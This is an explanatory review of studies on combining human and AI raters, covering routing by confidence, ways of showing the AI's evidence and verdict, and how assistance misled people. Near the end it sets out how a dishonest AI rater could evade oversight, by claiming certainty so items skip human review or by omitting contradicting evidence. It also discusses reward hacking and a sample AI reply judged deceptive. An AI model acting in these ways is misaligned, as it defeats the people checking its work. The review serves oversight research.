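In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined routing with assistance in a study at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and asked raters whether each sentence was accurate. Three people trained in fact-checking had already labelled every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

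The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. For example, it split a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs. It searched the web and picked out quotations, such as one giving 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries and one giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg. It then explained what the quotations implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

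The human raters were 475 people recruited online, whom the researchers hadn't selected for skill at fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Taking the majority of about five ratings per sentence raised the human figure to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority ratings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The researchers then let people's majority rating replace the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower:

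| Who rates the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People who see the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Without help, people were right on about 30 more of the 280 sentences than the AI was, a gain of 1.6% of the whole set. This small gain makes people and AI together more accurate than either alone, even though the people were much less accurate than the AI overall. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

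### Ten ways to show the AI's work

Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups of about 72 to find out what help to give people on the doubtful sentences. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's work, always with a warning that it could be misleading. "Evidence" here means the selected quotations with their links, shown with the search results. The debate group saw two complete cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

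The next table splits each group's accuracy by whether the AI's own verdict was right, including for groups that never saw the verdict:

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No clear change |
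| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Evidence was the only display that clearly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but it hurt them badly when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

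Showing raters only the evidence probably worked because an AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. If the AI had found the two figures about vitamin C and then called the sentence inaccurate, a rater who saw only the quotations could have compared 58.8 with 40 and got the right answer. A rater who also saw the AI's explanation might have accepted its mistake. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that help is useful to the extent that it lets people verify an answer. Search results alone contained much of the same information, but raters had to find the relevant lines themselves and took longer than with any other display.

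Debate did worse than researchers who favour it might have hoped. Raters who saw both cases did not over-rely on the AI, but they weren't more accurate (64.9%). This wasn't a strong test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest, so some raters may have ignored it.

#### Why the best display depends on routing

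A developer also needs to know which items people will see before choosing a display. At the rates in the table, raters who see the evidence, reasoning and verdict do better than raters who see only the evidence if the AI is right on more than about 74% of the items. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, so showing only the evidence was better. It was right on 87.7% of the full set, so showing the reasoning and verdict as well would be better there.

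But that display would still be a poor choice for the full set. If people responded to the full set as they did to the doubtful sentences, they would be right about 81% of the time, while the AI's ratings alone would be right 87.7% of the time. A team that tested displays on all its data might therefore pick the one with the verdict, add routing later, and end up showing people the verdict only on the items where it is least reliable.

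#### How strong the evidence is

The researchers compared each of nine displays with giving raters no help. With that many comparisons, a difference as large as the one for evidence could appear by chance up to about one time in five, even if none of the displays helped. The researchers also offered raters a bonus for being at least 80% accurate. With the bonus, raters scored 72.4% when shown evidence and 68.9% without help, so the difference was no longer clear. The bonus didn't stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

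The 91.3% in the first table comes from a later round, which the researchers opened to all previous participants. Those raters had more practice than the unaided raters in the row above, so some of the two-point gain over 89.3% may be due to practice rather than evidence. A third wave of experiments gives an idea of how much.

### What happened when raters got better

In the third wave, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then checked a lot of sentences. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the experiment with ten displays. Practice had therefore improved accuracy by about as much as evidence had.

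Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing the doubtful sentences to people still gave higher overall accuracy than the AI's 87.7%. Using people's majority ratings for those sentences gave 90.3% overall without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display.

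A likely reason is that the practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's searching saved them effort without telling them anything new. Its wrong verdicts could still mislead them, and they had more right answers that it could turn into wrong ones. Some of them may also have seen the same sentences in an earlier wave. If so, part of their improvement would come from familiarity with those sentences and wouldn't carry over to new ones.

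A developer's test of a display therefore goes out of date when the raters change, as well as when the AI does. Keeping the same raters for longer may also be cheaper than building them a better assistant.

### Routing and assistance on more varied tasks

Checking a single sentence suits human raters unusually well because they can often find the answer on the web. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested the same ideas on questions about science, long documents, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI may be deceiving someone. The study used GPT-5-mini as its AI and collected human ratings from more than 420 people recruited online.

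On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for routing questions to the AI or to people reached 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the AI alone. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could easily be zero. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached almost 78%. The rules they tried left 93% to 99% of the questions to the AI.

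They then tested two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the AI had got right, where raters' accuracy rose from about 44% to 61%. On questions the AI had got wrong, it rose from 19% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Raters also tended to stick with the first answer they saw, even when the second was right.

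#### Splitting a question into parts

The second kind of assistance was *subtask delegation*. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and asked people about the ones where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into one.

This worked on some factual questions, where the combined answers were right on 11 of 20, compared with 9 for people alone and 6 for the AI alone. On questions about long documents, accuracy rose from 37.5% for people alone to 62.5% for the combined answers. That improvement came from leaving the work to the AI, which also scored 62.5% alone and passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people.

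Subtask delegation got all 17 questions about deception wrong. If an AI in a transcript gave gardening advice while trying to manipulate the user, GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the raters had no chance to judge that. A developer can guard against this by adding the original question to every set of subtasks.

### Losing corrections without losing accuracy

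Shi and colleagues studied tasks closer to safety work, with 416 raters and 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. The AI models in the study included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Here the majority vote of three human raters was right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had given it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Combining them well could therefore improve accuracy much more than their similar averages suggest.

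With assistance, much of that room disappeared. One group of raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, in random order and without confidence figures. Another used a form of subtask delegation with Gemini. The table shows the accuracy of the majority of raters, with the last two columns split by whether the model that provided the help had been right when it answered the item by itself:

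| | All items | Change when AI right | When AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

People corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors without assistance and about 280 with it. The best possible result from choosing between the people and Sonnet therefore fell from 78% to about 72%. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss this and conclude that assistance made little difference.

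Some of the lost corrections involved unsafe plans for the household robot. Raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help but only 81.2% with Sonnet's answers, so the share they accepted nearly doubled. They also correctly accepted more of the safe plans, so the average partly hid the problem.

#### How the help misled people

Hiding Sonnet's preferences didn't stop people from following them. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and the right one was also listed, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list chose correctly. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have given 50%. Sonnet probably wrote a more convincing reason for the answer it preferred.

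In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The AI picked "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the AI replied that it had no information about their gender. All three raters who worked without help called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included the argument that the first answer had implied a gender, but also the argument that the second message was truthful because the AI had no such information. Two of the three raters who saw the list chose "not deceptive".

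Subtasks also misled people when Gemini had already filled them in. On one dataset, it had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Three raters each got a different set of filled-in facts and reached a different wrong answer. Gemini's own final answer was right, but the display didn't show it.

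(These examples come from a ranking of the items on which assistance changed people's answers the most, so they aren't typical.)

#### Whether assistance caused the loss

The researchers collected the ratings for each kind of assistance in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Only 11 people rated the robot plans without help, and a few careful raters among them could account for part of the difference in ratings of those plans.

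However, weaker raters should do worse whether the AI is right or wrong. The assisted groups did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as expected if they were following it. The experiment with ten displays found the same pattern for displays that included the verdict. Assistance is therefore the most plausible explanation, although the size of its effect is uncertain.

On one dataset, the researchers' software silently discarded 26% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from the subtask group, whose form restricted what they could type. The researchers report that this mistake, which others could easily make, accounted for most of the subtask group's apparent advantage until they fixed it.

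#### Why routing recovered so little

Shi and colleagues also tried routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. This is a strict standard, because a developer often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better on a given task. Across all test items, simply using the side whose answers were more consistent scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between the two sides on every item would have scored 79.1%.

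The main problem was confident errors. The researchers asked Sonnet each question five times, and on the unsafe robot plans it often gave the same wrong answer every time. The simple rule then kept that answer, which blocked 39 corrections people had made. On the three datasets where corrections matter most for safety, which cover unsafe plans, deception and sabotage, one rule based on agreement and two based on the question's content all missed the same 59% or so of people's corrections. On the other five datasets, the corrections that all three rules missed made up only 3% to 4% of the total.

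Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration, but it didn't make them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Routing items to people improves accuracy only if they do better than the AI on those items. In the fact-checking study, people were right on 71.3% of the doubtful sentences and the AI on 60.5%. On the low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people's majority answer was right on 35.2% and the AI's on 37.7%. Sending those questions to people could therefore improve accuracy only if the routing rule also picked out the ones people could answer.

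One reason for the difference is the kind of task. A person with a search engine may easily check a doubtful sentence about history, but when an AI is unsure about a hard physics question, most people recruited online know even less. Shi and colleagues found that when the AI's answers varied, people were more often right about cultural customs, while Sonnet was more often right about puzzles. A single threshold for all tasks would therefore send people many items on which they do worse than the AI.

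*The quality of the confidence score* also differed. Jain and colleagues trained their model specifically to check facts and calculated its confidence from about 33 usable runs per sentence. GPT-5-mini's confidence was self-reported. On the deception questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so no threshold on that score could find the errors.

Whether the assistant could search the web probably mattered a great deal. The assistant in the fact-checking study searched the web and showed people what it had found. Shi and colleagues' assistants couldn't search, so on factual questions they could only offer what the model had learned in training, along with reasons for believing it. On one set of such questions, Sonnet's list lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. The researchers don't know how many raters searched the web themselves, but those who had been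 doing so may have stopped when they saw a list of plausible answers.

The studies also gave help on different items. The experiment with ten displays and the study of GPT-5-mini gave it only where the AI was unsure, whereas Shi and colleagues gave it on every item, including those where the AI was confidently wrong. A confident model may write more persuasive reasons. Help could also lower accuracy further in Shi and colleagues' study, because without it their raters were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with only 19% for people judging GPT-5-mini's low-confidence errors.

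*Practice* can also change the result, as the third wave of the fact-checking study showed. Most raters in the other two studies were probably closer to the fact-checking study's beginners than to its practised raters, so they might be more likely to benefit from good evidence. But nobody has tested an evidence-only display on deception, sabotage or unsafe plans.

The studies mostly agree that showing people the AI's answers makes them more accurate when the AI is right, but helps little or makes them less accurate when it is wrong. The most promising exception so far is showing people evidence without a verdict, but that result comes from a single task, and the method stopped helping once the raters had practised.

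### Whether people should stay in the process

If AI raters keep improving, people may eventually do better on too few items to matter. Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved anyway.

Their first reason is that people and AI may continue to have different weaknesses. In training, a model can learn to exploit any regular mistake its rater makes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Suppose an AI rater always accepts a false statement if it comes with an official-looking reference. The model would learn to add such references, and its marks would keep rising. A person who checked some of the references could notice the problem. CriticGPT had a similar weakness, because versions that found more real bugs also invented more. Human corrections could therefore be disproportionately useful, even if people check only a small share of the items.

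This argument requires people to judge independently of the AI, and AI assistance can prevent that. If raters read the AI's explanation and then accept the same official-looking references that the AI accepted, they share its weakness. A developer who wants people to check AI raters should have them rate some items without any help, even if this lowers their average accuracy.

Jain and colleagues' second reason is that people have to say what they value. They argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, and that an AI can't work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. This is convincing when raters judge their own preferences, but less so when they have to guess someone else's. In one dataset from Shi and colleagues, raters tried to pick which of two replies a user had preferred. They were right 46% of the time, and Sonnet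 was right 53% of the time. Both might have done better if they had seen the earlier conversation. Still, the result is a reason to ask the affected people directly instead of hiring others to speak for them.

The third reason is trust, since a capable AI might deliberately give false ratings, for instance to protect another model or to influence its own training. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that people can also sabotage a process, but point out that institutions have long experience of guarding against this. But keeping a person in the process doesn't protect against a dishonest AI if the AI decides what she sees. Under confidence-based routing, it could keep an item from her by claiming to be certain. If it selects the evidence, it could show her only genuine quotations but leave out the one that contradicts its verdict. To protect against this, the process would need to send her some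 items at random, and let her search for evidence herself or use tools that the AI doesn't control.

One argument against keeping people in the checking process is cost. In the fact-checking study, about five people rated each doubtful sentence, and each person managed about 15 ratings an hour, so the 280 sentences would take about 95 hours of work. With evidence, people rated about 67 more sentences correctly than the AI did, so each additional correct rating took nearly an hour and a half. For some kinds of output, a developer might get more from spending that money on a better AI rater. If people with AI help are also no more accurate than the AI alone, as with CriticGPT, their approval may make a process look safer than it is.

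Developers can use AI raters and still have people label the examples used to train and test them, write the rules they apply, and check samples of their work. Each of these tasks takes much less time than having people rate every item. But an error in a rule or a test set affects every rating that depends on it, so the people doing this work need more skill and more time for each decision.

AI raters also become harder to test as they improve. The AI's 87.7% accuracy is the share of sentences on which it agreed with three trained fact-checkers. If an AI rater became better than those fact-checkers, some of its right answers would count as errors, and the test could no longer show whether to believe the rater or the fact-checkers. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect, and note that there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as those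 about morality.
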